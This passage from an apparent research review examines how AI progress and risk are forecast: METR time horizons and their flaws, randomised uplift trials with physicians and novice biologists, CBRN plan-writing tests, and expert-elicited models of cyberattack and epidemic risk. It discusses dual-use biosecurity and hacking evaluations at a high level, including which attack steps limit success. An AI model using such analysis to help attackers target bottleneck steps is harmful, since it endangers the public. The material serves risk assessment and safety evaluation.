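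*METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts that growth in time horizons will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizeable share of the compute developers buy. Until then, developers can scale up reinforcement learning faster than their total compute grows. A straight line through the recent horizons can't show when this faster scaling will stop.

### Running out of long tasks

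Evaluators can find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time only if they have tasks it often fails. METR is running short of such tasks. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the enlarged task set as nearly saturated, and METR has warned since May that estimates above 16 hours from that set are unreliable.

In a hypothetical test with 31 tasks of eight hours each and β = 0.6, a model with a 30-hour horizon should pass about 76% of the tasks, and one with a 60-hour horizon about 85%. That is a difference of only three tasks, which could easily be due to chance. Nine months before METR's November update, its estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which included a working week.

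Many of the task lengths are uncertain too. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in the January set and estimated the rest. Timing people on long tasks is slow and expensive. If three people each spent 40 hours on a task at $100 an hour, timing it would cost $12,000, even if all of them succeeded. If the length of task models can finish keeps growing at its current pace, doubling the length of the longest tasks would keep the test useful for less than four more months.

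In the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) respond to this problem with a larger set of tasks and a newer measure, METR's own capability index (MCI). An index such as Epoch's estimates a test's difficulty from which models pass it, so it can include tasks that nobody has timed. This makes it easier to add hard or open-ended work as models improve. The drawback is that scores on such an index can't be read as human hours, which was the main attraction of the time horizon.

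*BRIDGE* (2026) criticizes METR's method for needing a separate human study for each benchmark, and instead tries to predict human completion times from models' results. This could save a great deal of work, but it assumes that models and people find the same tasks hard, so it is likely to be least reliable for the kinds of work where they don't.

### Whether longer means harder

The fitted curve's only input is the time a person takes, but a task may take a long time because it has many steps, because each step is difficult, or because the person has to learn something first. *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* gives the example of speeding up a program on a graphics processor. Someone who knows the program might be faster than METR's testers, and someone new to graphics processors might be much slower.

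Longer tasks also tend to require more specialised knowledge, so a rising horizon could reflect broader expertise as well as greater persistence. For example, a model that handles long tasks well but knows nothing about graphics processors would get a short horizon if most of the long tasks in the test needed that knowledge. A little extra training on the subject could then raise its horizon sharply without making it more persistent. A developer worried that a model could secretly do a month of ordinary office work would need to know whether its expertise or its persistence had changed.

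Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested how the time a task takes humans relates to its difficulty for AI. Using 228 tasks and 26 models, they replaced the assumed straight line with a flexible curve. Difficulty hardly changed across tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes and rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

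This may have made some past progress look too fast. METR's trend since 2023 starts with versions of GPT-4 at about 3.5 minutes, near the beginning of the flat stretch, where a small improvement can multiply the horizon several times. The effect matters less for current models, whose horizons are far above 30 minutes.

The human times also contain errors, because METR averages only the successful attempts and treats the result as exact. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis, also accounted for the failed attempts, which raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If METR's testers were systematically faster or slower than typical experts, by as much as individuals differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

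An error that multiplies every task's length by the same factor doesn't affect the doubling time, because it moves the whole trend up or down without changing its slope, but an error that grows with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler suspects that METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people. Suppose the measured horizon rose from 1 hour to 16 in 20 months, which is four doublings, or one every five months. If the people who timed the short tasks would have needed twice as long on the 16-hour ones, the true increase would be five doublings, or one every four months. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

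METR also found similar exponential trends in fields other than software, but the horizons were very different, and it expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. A one-week horizon on software tasks therefore doesn't imply a one-week horizon in a biology laboratory. Even within one field, a model may finish in minutes a task that would take a person weeks, yet fail at simple spatial reasoning that a person does almost instantly.

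### Passing the tests and doing the job

METR's standard tasks have clear instructions and a result that software can check, so models have probably had a lot of reinforcement learning on similar work. Real jobs often have vague goals and depend on unwritten knowledge. METR's human times are for newcomers to a project, such as freelance contractors, who are usually slower than experienced members of the team.

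Kwa and colleagues rated their tasks for "messiness", the features that make a task resemble difficult real-world work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model in the original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and argues that this should have been the headline. That's a fair criticism of how people used the chart, but those models are now old, and their low success rate in 2025 doesn't show how fast success rates have risen since.

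METR also found that agents did substantially worse when people judged the whole piece of work than under automatic scoring. A program can pass every test and still be unusable because it lacks documentation, breaks the project's conventions or is impossible to maintain. *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* mentions a later METR study of SWE-bench, the benchmark of real software fixes, in which project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests.

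How much this lowers a model's horizon depends on which changes people reject. If they rejected half of the passing work at every task length, a model would need a 100% pass rate to have a 50% chance of producing usable work. METR's curve never reaches 100%, so the model's usable 50% horizon would be zero, even if it passed the tests on most week-long tasks. In practice, people probably accept simple changes more often than complicated ones, which would leave the model with a short but useful horizon.

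The November update included work that requires more judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two examples. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations clearly useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Epoch AI found a similar weakness when it tried six models on its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met Epoch AI's standard for employees.

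The largest claimed gap comes from data inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared OpenAI's and Google's own figures for real work with horizons extrapolated from METR's data through the ECI. At 80% success, the extrapolation for the same models was 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. By these ratios, OpenAI's internal figure was about 12 minutes and Google's about 9. For the best models on 1 September, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours.

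These numbers matter because AI research can only become automatic if AI takes over the work of the companies' researchers. But an 80% horizon is very sensitive to tasks that models fail for reasons unrelated to length. One objection Naam discusses is that some real tasks may be impossible. To see how much this could matter, we can start with a model that has a 50% horizon of 10 hours and β = 0.6, then suppose that nobody can do 15% of its tasks.

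| | All tasks possible | 15% impossible |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 10 hours | 6.6 hours |
| 80% horizon | 2 hours | 24 minutes |

Both columns describe the same model, but its 50% horizon falls by a third and its 80% horizon falls by four fifths. If slightly more than 20% of the tasks were impossible, it would have no 80% horizon. Some of the gap Naam found could therefore come from impossible or badly specified requests. The gap would still matter to a company trying to automate its research, because real work includes such requests, and a good employee would notice the problem and ask about it.

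Naam also argues that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. This is a more serious challenge than the gap itself, because if real-world horizons grew as fast as METR's, they would only reach any given level later, while slower growth would make METR's trend a worse guide each month.

### What happened when developers used the models

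METR has also tested whether AI helps people finish work sooner, which a time horizon can't measure. In a randomised trial in early 2025, experienced open-source developers worked on their own projects, with AI allowed on some tasks and forbidden on others. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, even though they thought it had made them faster.

The best models at the time had horizons of about an hour, so they could do many of METR's tasks alone, yet they slowed these developers down. The two results are compatible because the developers had less to gain from a model than a newcomer would. They knew their projects well and had high standards for what they would accept. They also had to spend time writing instructions, waiting for answers and correcting mistakes.

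The trial is a poor guide to current tools. METR repeated it with newer ones and reported in February 2026 that AI was probably speeding developers up, but it couldn't tell by how much. Many developers no longer wanted to do certain tasks without AI and kept those tasks out of the study. If AI helped most on those tasks, the study would underestimate its benefit.

METR's latest pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids that problem by giving every participant AI. Each participant was randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and had eight hours of working time to make the same model-training script run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

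This design can track progress even when nobody is willing to work without AI, and it gives a result in human hours. But it measures one model's advantage over another, so it can't show how much either helps compared with no AI. The study also used only one task, and a script's running time is the kind of result that software can check.

### Why the trend is still useful

No other measure of autonomous work has followed as regular a trend for as long as the horizon has. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* takes this regularity as a sign that the horizon measures something real, and credits the horizon with putting very different tasks on a common scale. The horizon also agrees closely with Epoch's index. Most criticisms apply more to the horizon's level than to the direction of its trend.

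The horizon is also relevant to safety because it bears on how much work a model could do before a person needs to step in. The original tasks were meant to reflect skills that would help an AI agent with AI research, one of the main things safety teams want to forecast. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) rightly points out that the chart doesn't measure how likely an AI takeover is or how many jobs AI could replace. But the chart can indicate when a developer should stop assuming that a model will get stuck on a long task.

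If the true horizon keeps growing at the measured rate, overestimating its length makes forecasts too early by a fixed amount of time. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a horizon that is too high by a factor of 2.3, as in ErnestScribbler's test, makes the forecast about four months too early. Even Naam's factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would make it 18 months too early. A developer could allow for that in its plans, but it would first have to check that the horizon on its own real work is growing as fast as on METR's tasks.

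## From exam scores to what people achieve with a model

A time horizon describes a model working on its own, but many threat models involve a person who asks a model for help and acts on its answers. The relevant measure in those cases is uplift, or how much better people do at a task with the model than with the tools they would otherwise use. Research in medicine and biology suggests that exam scores can be a poor predictor of uplift, so forecasting exam scores, which are cheaper to measure, may not be an adequate substitute for forecasting uplift.

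### How an uplift trial works

Researchers recruit people who resemble the users they are worried about, give everyone the same task, and randomly assign each person to one of two groups. The control group gets ordinary tools, usually the internet with AI features blocked. The treatment group gets the same tools plus one or more models. People who choose to use AI may be more skilled or motivated than people who don't, and random assignment keeps researchers from mistaking those differences for an effect of the model.

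The outcome measured has to be people's performance, such as a correct diagnosis or a successful experiment. Asking people whether the model helped isn't enough. In METR's early trial, software developers thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. It also helps if graders don't know which group the work came from.

There are several ways to express the result. Suppose 5% of the control group and 18% of the treatment group succeed.

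| Measure | Calculation | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | 18% − 5% | 13 points |
| Risk ratio | 18% / 5% | 3.6 |
| Odds ratio | (18/82) / (5/95) | 4.2 |

The odds ratio can mislead without the underlying rates. If half the control group had succeeded, the same odds ratio of 4.2 would mean that 81% of the treatment group did, only 1.6 times as many.

### Doctors with a fallible adviser

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) describes an experiment with 46 licensed physicians who assess skin conditions in their work. Each completed 16 rounds with a model that cited its sources, which gave 736 paired decisions. The invitation didn't mention that the model's answers or citations were wrong on some questions. The model had answered about 86% of the questions in the pool correctly. Its help made the physicians more accurate, but they also relied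 on it when they shouldn't have.

The model's 86% score leaves a wide range of possible scores for a physician who uses it. A hypothetical physician who gets 70% right alone, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the model's, would score 70% by ignoring the model and 86% by always following it. If they could tell when the model was wrong and used their own judgement in those cases, they would score 86% + 0.70 × 14%, or about 96%.

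A simple formula separates the model's part from the user's:

success = m·f + (1 − m)·r

Here m is the chance that the model would give the right answer if asked properly, f is the chance that the user gets that answer out of the model, understands it and follows it, and r is the chance that the user succeeds even though the model is wrong. The formula assumes that a user who misses the model's right answer fails. If m = 0.90, f = 0.50 and r = 0.10, the user succeeds 46% of the time. Raising m to 0.98 adds about 3 percentage points, while raising f to 0.80 adds 27.

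An exam measures only m. For members of the public, f could be quite low, since they have to decide which symptoms to mention and may not recognise good advice among several suggestions. The measured value of m also depends on how the test is set up. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) reports that test format affects how often consumer health models seem to fail at triage, which means judging how urgently someone needs care. That study had no human participants, so it can't show what patients would have done with the advice.

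### The Virology Capabilities Test

This matters most for safety policy in biology, because companies have tied safeguards to whether a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. According to Ho and Berg, automatically marked benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk tests in mid-2025, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

The most demanding of the common tests is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Test-takers must work out what has gone wrong in a laboratory procedure and how to fix it. The questions draw on tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice and seldom write down, and the question writers tried to make the answers impossible to find online. The version in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) has 279 questions, of which 172 need images, and leaves out explicitly hazardous material.

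Each question lists several statements, and an answer counts only if it selects all the true ones and no false ones. With six statements, a random guess has a 1 in 64 chance of being right. Expert virologists with internet access average 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. If every question had six statements and mistakes were independent, that score would mean judging 78% of the statements correctly. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of the experts in early 2025.

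Ho and Berg think VCT is much more informative about risk than two other common benchmarks, LAB-Bench and WMDP. LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, tests whether a model would make a useful biology research assistant. It covers general biology and relies on published information. In one part, the question writers planted errors in public laboratory protocols and asked models to find them. It isn't clear that these resemble the errors people make, and someone following a public protocol would have the correct version. WMDP's questions often read like a science quiz, and a model can answer many of them through shortcuts, as we have already seen.

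VCT comes closer to testing the problems that would stop an amateur, and in June 2025 it was the only one of the three tests that models had not saturated. But Ho and Berg remain sceptical of inferring uplift from any test of this kind. Even if a model can explain how to rescue a failed experiment, a beginner may not be able to describe the failure to it or carry out the repair.

Companies' own uplift trials should fill this gap, but they can be hard to interpret. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic set one threshold for significant extra risk at five times the control group's score. The control group scored 25%, so reaching the threshold would require 125%. That may make sense if scores can exceed 100%, but Anthropic didn't publish the range or the marking scheme.

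### Large gains on written questions

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether beginners do better on such benchmarks when they can use models. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between the internet alone and the internet plus models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Another 47 people, who could program, did longer computer-based tasks under one of these two conditions. They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

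On VCT, the novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, while experts using the internet scored 22.2%. On a similar test about human pathogens, the novices' score rose from 10.4% to 41.3% with models, and experts scored 31.0%. Experts outscored the novices with models only on a molecular biology test, by 32.5% to 25.3%. Across all eight benchmarks, models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

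The paper describes this as being "4.16 times more accurate", and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, repeats the figure. But 4.16 is an odds ratio (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and accuracy itself rose about 3.5-fold. All-or-nothing marking also widens the gap. Under the same six-statement assumption, VCT scores of 5.1% and 27.7% correspond to judging 61% and 81% of the statements correctly. That is still a large improvement, and the novices with models did better even when the researchers gave partial credit.

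The gain is hard to dismiss as noise, but most of the benchmarks in the study depend on the same ten people. Models made no real difference on one of the longer tasks, designing a virology experiment, where the group without them scored 58% and the group with them 53%. Everyone on that task received the key scientific paper, so much of the models' help on other tasks may have been in finding the right information. If so, uplift depends heavily on what the control group can already find.

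Models often did better alone than novices did with their help. On LAB-Bench, a model alone scored 60.5%, while novices with models scored 42.2%. About 83% of the participants tried to check the models' answers, and half expressed uncertainty when models disagreed. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. These novices seem to have trusted their models too little, whereas the physicians trusted theirs too much, and the models' exam scores didn't measure either problem.

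On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, people with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. The difference could show the value of people and models working together, but a few participants had found questions from the exam online.

### Expert-level help without uplift

Answering a question is easier than planning a whole operation. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), an Amazon team tested planning by asking 527 participants, most with a little relevant education, to write plans for fictional chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some used an unreleased model, some used only the internet, and some wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model the next day. Experts scored the plans without knowing which ones were produced with the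 model.

The team defined material uplift in advance. On at least one measure of quality, the model had to produce a statistically significant improvement of at least a tenth of the scale, both for people starting from scratch and for people revising. Separately, experts judged how often the model's instructions reached the level of an experienced teacher with a doctorate.

| Field | Expert-level instruction | Material uplift |
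|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | no |
| Biological | 19% | no |
| Radiological | 68% | yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | no |

The quality of the model's instruction is almost identical in the chemical and radiological rows, but only one shows material uplift. A y-axis that measured output quality would have indicated the same level of risk in both fields.

"No" here means that the improvement didn't pass the team's threshold, though a smaller one could still matter. Nobody carried out the plans, so the experts had to estimate how likely the plans were to work. The result also depends on the safeguards around a model. After Amazon trained the model against the problems it had found and updated its filters, a repeat test no longer showed material uplift in any field.

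The biology result seems to clash with the large gains on written questions, but the studies used different models and different people, and they measured different kinds of outcomes. One more correct answer raises a novice's VCT score, but it may barely change an expert's opinion of a long plan that still has serious mistakes elsewhere.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The strongest evidence on practical work comes from a trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The research nonprofit Active Site ran the trial from June to August 2025 in a real laboratory with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Everyone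 first had four hours of training in how to use models.

Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work through five tasks, using harmless stand-ins for dangerous material. Together the tasks modelled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants got goals but no instructions, and had to find out for themselves which methods, materials and equipment to use. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group they came from.

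The main outcome was finishing all three core tasks. Four people with models did so (5.2%), and five without them (6.6%). The ratio between the groups was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The results for each task come from the team's own summary, Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring tiny volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
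| Keeping human cells alive (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling pieces of DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The largest, on growing cells, came close and was significant among participants who attended nearly every session (80% against 63%). On that task, the group with models also succeeded about six days earlier.

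When Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, the group with access to AI was ahead on 21. After seeing the data, they also combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that access to AI multiplied success on a typical task of this kind by 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). AI most likely helped a little, and a very large effect is improbable.

### Why the written and laboratory results differ

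The two kinds of study set different tasks, so a model can help a lot with one and little with the other. Both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single model. Watching someone is an easier way to learn how healthy cells look, or how to avoid contaminating them, than reading a description. Professional scientists seem to have a similar experience. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* covers a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

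Some biosecurity researchers think people overestimate this barrier. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock, Mak and several colleagues argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is poor protection. The trial gives them some support, because more than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells, which the organisers had expected to be difficult.

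A closer look at the trial also suggests that some of the failures were due to the models rather than the participants' lab skills. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, describes how researchers from SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' chat logs and laboratory notebooks. They focused on the DNA task, which starts with choosing materials and a method, a step that can be done entirely at a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people with models as requesting the right materials, but many of them had also requested wrong ones and then used those.

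By the new count, only 29 people made a choice that could have worked. Twelve of them finished the task, so the success rate at the hands-on stage was 41%, not the 21% implied by the earlier count. At that rate, about 25 of the 60 people who requested any materials would have finished, instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, since those who chose well may also have been better in the laboratory. But it suggests that wrong answers from the models (a low m in the earlier formula) reduced the number of successes about as much as poor laboratory skill did.

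Participants also used the models poorly. Those with access sent 23 prompts a day on average, but 40% never uploaded a picture, an obvious step when an experiment looks wrong. Beginners may not know which details to mention, and they may not notice when an answer is wrong. Participants who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, the group with models came to see them as less useful, while the group without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

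A longer trial might also have led the group with models to complete more tasks, since that group got further through most procedures without finishing more of them.

Finally, the trial was too small because fewer people finished than its designers had expected. They had planned for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. The trial ended up with only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, which would have raised completion from 6.6% to about 12%. By a standard calculation, it would have needed about 320 people in each group to detect that effect four times out of five. The lack of a statistically significant uplift is therefore only weak evidence that the models didn't help.

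A smaller laboratory study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), found a difference in the same direction, but the result was inconclusive. Ten inexperienced employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory attempted a three-day task with harmless bacteria. Three of the five who could use OpenAI's o1 finished at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If the model made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would still appear about a quarter of the time. In preparatory sessions with another version of ChatGPT, the model's instructions repeatedly included pressing a red button that the machines didn't have.

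Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that a good trial needs a task that almost nobody in the control group can finish, because otherwise there is no room for improvement. The larger trial shows the risk of choosing such a hard task. If nearly everyone in both groups fails, the result is as uninformative as a benchmark on which every model scores zero. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend splitting the work into segments that participants can attempt even after failing an earlier one, and recording in detail how participants use the model.

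### Results for models that have been replaced

The laboratory trial found no significant uplift on its main outcome, but it tested models from mid-2025, so the result does not cover the models of late 2026. The longest time horizon on METR's software tasks has grown many times over since mid-2025. Hong and colleagues also warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

Those software results don't transfer directly to a laboratory, but there is more specific evidence of change. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the serious mistakes in the chat logs, and cope better with badly written prompts. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites evidence that current frontier models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live, dangerous virus from synthetic DNA. That evidence is about the model's guidance rather than what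 users achieve with it, and the trial showed how much can go wrong between guidance and a finished experiment. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described uplift studies with more advanced models as future work.

Benchmarks are moving closer to practical work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks that use raw data from routine experiments, including failed experiments and ambiguous images. Earlier benchmarks mostly used tidy figures chosen for publication. Reading messy results correctly is one of the skills novices needed help with, so these tasks should be a better proxy than a quiz. They still don't test whether a beginner would take a usable picture.

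### Too few points for a curve

Cost is less of an obstacle to trials than one might expect. According to one of its organisers, writing for METR, the laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Evaluators can rerun a benchmark on each new model for very little money, but that advantage shrinks if the benchmark becomes too easy for new models within months. Skilled staff are harder to find than money, and the trial occupied four people for more than a year.

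A more serious problem is that trials are slow. Companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four frontier models came out while the trial was running, and the results appeared six months after it ended. The organiser therefore suggests running large trials about every six months, separately from product releases, and using them to check what scores on the faster benchmarks mean. If a trial shows that a released model is more dangerous than expected, the company can tighten its safeguards. This works only for models the company still controls, since weights can't be recalled once they are public.

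Even on that schedule, uplift would make a poor y-axis for a scaling law. Suppose researchers ran five trials over two years, each as imprecise as the first, and fitted a trend to the ratio between the groups. The margin of error on the ratio's yearly growth would be a factor of about 2.1 in either direction. If the true ratio were growing by 50% a year, the researchers could easily estimate anything from a 30% fall to a tripling each year. Trials would become more precise if more people finished the tasks, but a safety team would want its forecast before then.

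The comparison would also change over time. To keep AI out of the control group, Hong and colleagues had to block every chatbot and the summaries that search engines now show by default. Fewer and fewer people use the internet without these tools, and those who do may be unusual. A later trial might instead compare a new model with an older one, as METR did in its pilot with Fable 5 and Opus 4.6. Using the same older model in every trial would give the results a common reference point, much as shared benchmarks do for the models in a capability index.

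To check benchmarks with trials, researchers would need several models of different strengths, each with an exam score and a measured uplift. The laboratory trial gave its participants many models at once, so it provides only one data point. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, and the organiser says adding another model is straightforward. But if researchers split 153 people into a control group and four groups with different models, each group would have about 31 people, of whom about two would finish at 2025 completion rates.

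## Turning a measured score into an estimate of risk

An uplift trial can measure how much a model helps people with a task, but not how many people would misuse that help or how much damage they would do. Researchers have to account for those quantities to plot risk itself on the y-axis. Several teams have tried, mostly by asking experts to estimate the quantities that nobody can measure.

### The basic formula

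The usual starting point is

expected harm per year = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × damage per success

An attack normally takes several steps and fails if any of them fails, so the probability of success is itself a product:

P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2) × …

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have worked, so the steps don't have to be independent.

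Suppose 100 actors each make two attempts a year at an attack with three steps, and each success does $1 million of damage.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Success | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 2% | $4 million |
| Model that helps with step 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 3.6% | $7.2 million |
| Model that helps with step 3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 6% | $12 million |

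The second model raises the risk more, even though it adds only 20 percentage points to its step and the first adds 40. Perfect help with step 1 could at most double the harm, while perfect help with step 3 would multiply it by ten. A benchmark is therefore informative about this risk only if it measures the limiting step, the one attackers are least likely to get through.

The limiting step can also change. If a later model raised the probability of success at step 3 to 0.9, step 2 would become the main obstacle, and the developer would need a different test. A model can increase harm without making any attack more likely to succeed. If it made attacks so cheap that twice as many people attempted them, and each person tried twice as often, the harm would quadruple.

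### Asking experts what a score means

Nobody has data that link benchmark scores to successful attacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) therefore uses expert judgement instead, as the nuclear power industry does for some of its risks.

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried turning benchmark results into risk estimates for one step of one scenario. In the scenario, a criminal group has tricked its way into a large company's systems, and the step is to develop and deploy malware there. Professional forecasters had put the group's chance of managing this without AI at 25%. The researchers showed cybersecurity experts five tasks from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises. The fastest human teams had taken between 7 minutes and 5½ hours to solve these five. For each task,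 the experts estimated the criminal group's chance of success if it had an AI model that could solve that task but none harder. The experts answered alone, discussed their answers in one of two groups, and then answered again.

The estimates were 30% to 35% for the models of the time and 40% to 65% for a model that could solve the hardest tasks. On the hardest task, the final answers averaged 58%, but they were 70%, 70% and 75% in one group and 38% and 38% in the other. If the rest of the formula stayed the same, the first group's answers would roughly triple the expected harm, while the second group's would raise it by half.

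The two groups disagreed about whether the exercises were a valid measure of risk. The first thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that solves hard exercises would help them a great deal. The second thought that real malware development involves many connected problems, which isolated exercises don't test. Murray and colleagues point out that more exercises of the same kind wouldn't settle this, and they recommend tests closer to real attacks, such as uplift studies.

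The pilot was also very small. Only five people's answers on the hardest task counted, and because each group discussed its answers, these may amount to little more than two independent views. Participants had 15 minutes for each task, and some felt that seeing the tasks in order of difficulty pushed their estimates upwards. They also differed on whether they assumed the model could solve a task reliably or had solved it once.

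### Nine models of cyberattack

A larger study from the same organisation, SaferAI, estimated every term in the formula. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They split each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics, and estimated the risk without AI from incident data, case studies and expert review.

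They then considered 24 cybersecurity benchmarks and rejected most, often because the team thought their multiple-choice questions too unrealistic or because a language model did the marking. They kept Cybench and BountyBench, which uses real software vulnerabilities. Neither tests social engineering (deceiving people into giving access), so the experts had to extrapolate from a model's hacking skill for the steps that involve it.

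Nine experts made estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. Each expert gave up to 50 estimates in each of two rounds, covering ten uncertain factors at five levels of AI ability. Repeating this for the other eight scenarios was too much work, so the team prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

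To combine the estimates, a computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from the ranges that expert gave, and multiplies the values. Many repetitions produce a distribution of yearly losses that reflects both each expert's uncertainty and the disagreement between experts. Multiplying the factors also compounds their errors. If each of the formula's four factors could be three times too high or too low, and the errors were independent, the product would typically be off by a factor of up to nine (3^√4). If one expert was three times too high on all four, that expert's product would be 81 times too high.

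In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the best models of October 2025 than without AI, and even higher with a hypothetical model that could do all the benchmark tasks. None of the four factors drove the increase in every scenario.

In the other two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and espionage by leading states, the estimated risk fell. The simulated experts expected unreliable AI tools to hinder skilled attackers, which is possible. But they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which can wrongly lower an average. Suppose an attack without AI does $1 million of damage nine times out of ten and $50 million the tenth time, an average of $5.9 million. If an estimator forgets the rare disaster and puts the damage with AI at $2 million, the average falls by two thirds even though the typical damage has doubled.

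In the ransomware scenario, simulated experts gave probabilities within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were as much as 70% lower. The human experts estimated a much larger rise in total risk, in places more than ten times as large. They also disagreed with one another more about quantities than about probabilities, and the disagreement grew as the hypothetical model became more capable. Experts can learn something from benchmarks about whether a model can perform a step, but very little about how many criminals will adopt a new tool.

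Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. They think the models are better suited to comparing options, such as which defences to strengthen first.

### Estimates of epidemic risk

Researchers can also skip the individual steps and ask people to estimate the final risk. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records. Participants estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then gave new estimates assuming each of 13 hypothetical advances in AI. The median expert's initial estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% on the assumption that models matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, the troubleshooting exam described earlier.

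Most participants expected this to happen after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 did it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

A later survey suggests that experts do not now put the risk at 1.5%. Parry, Williams and colleagues' *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* surveyed 77 people after the o3 result, in connection with Active Site's laboratory trial. Their median estimate of the probability of a similar outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3%. The comparison isn't exact, because the people were different and the definition of an outbreak was slightly broader. The first group may have been imagining a world in which AI had advanced rapidly in every way. The test result came without those other advances, and seems to have been less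 alarming on its own.

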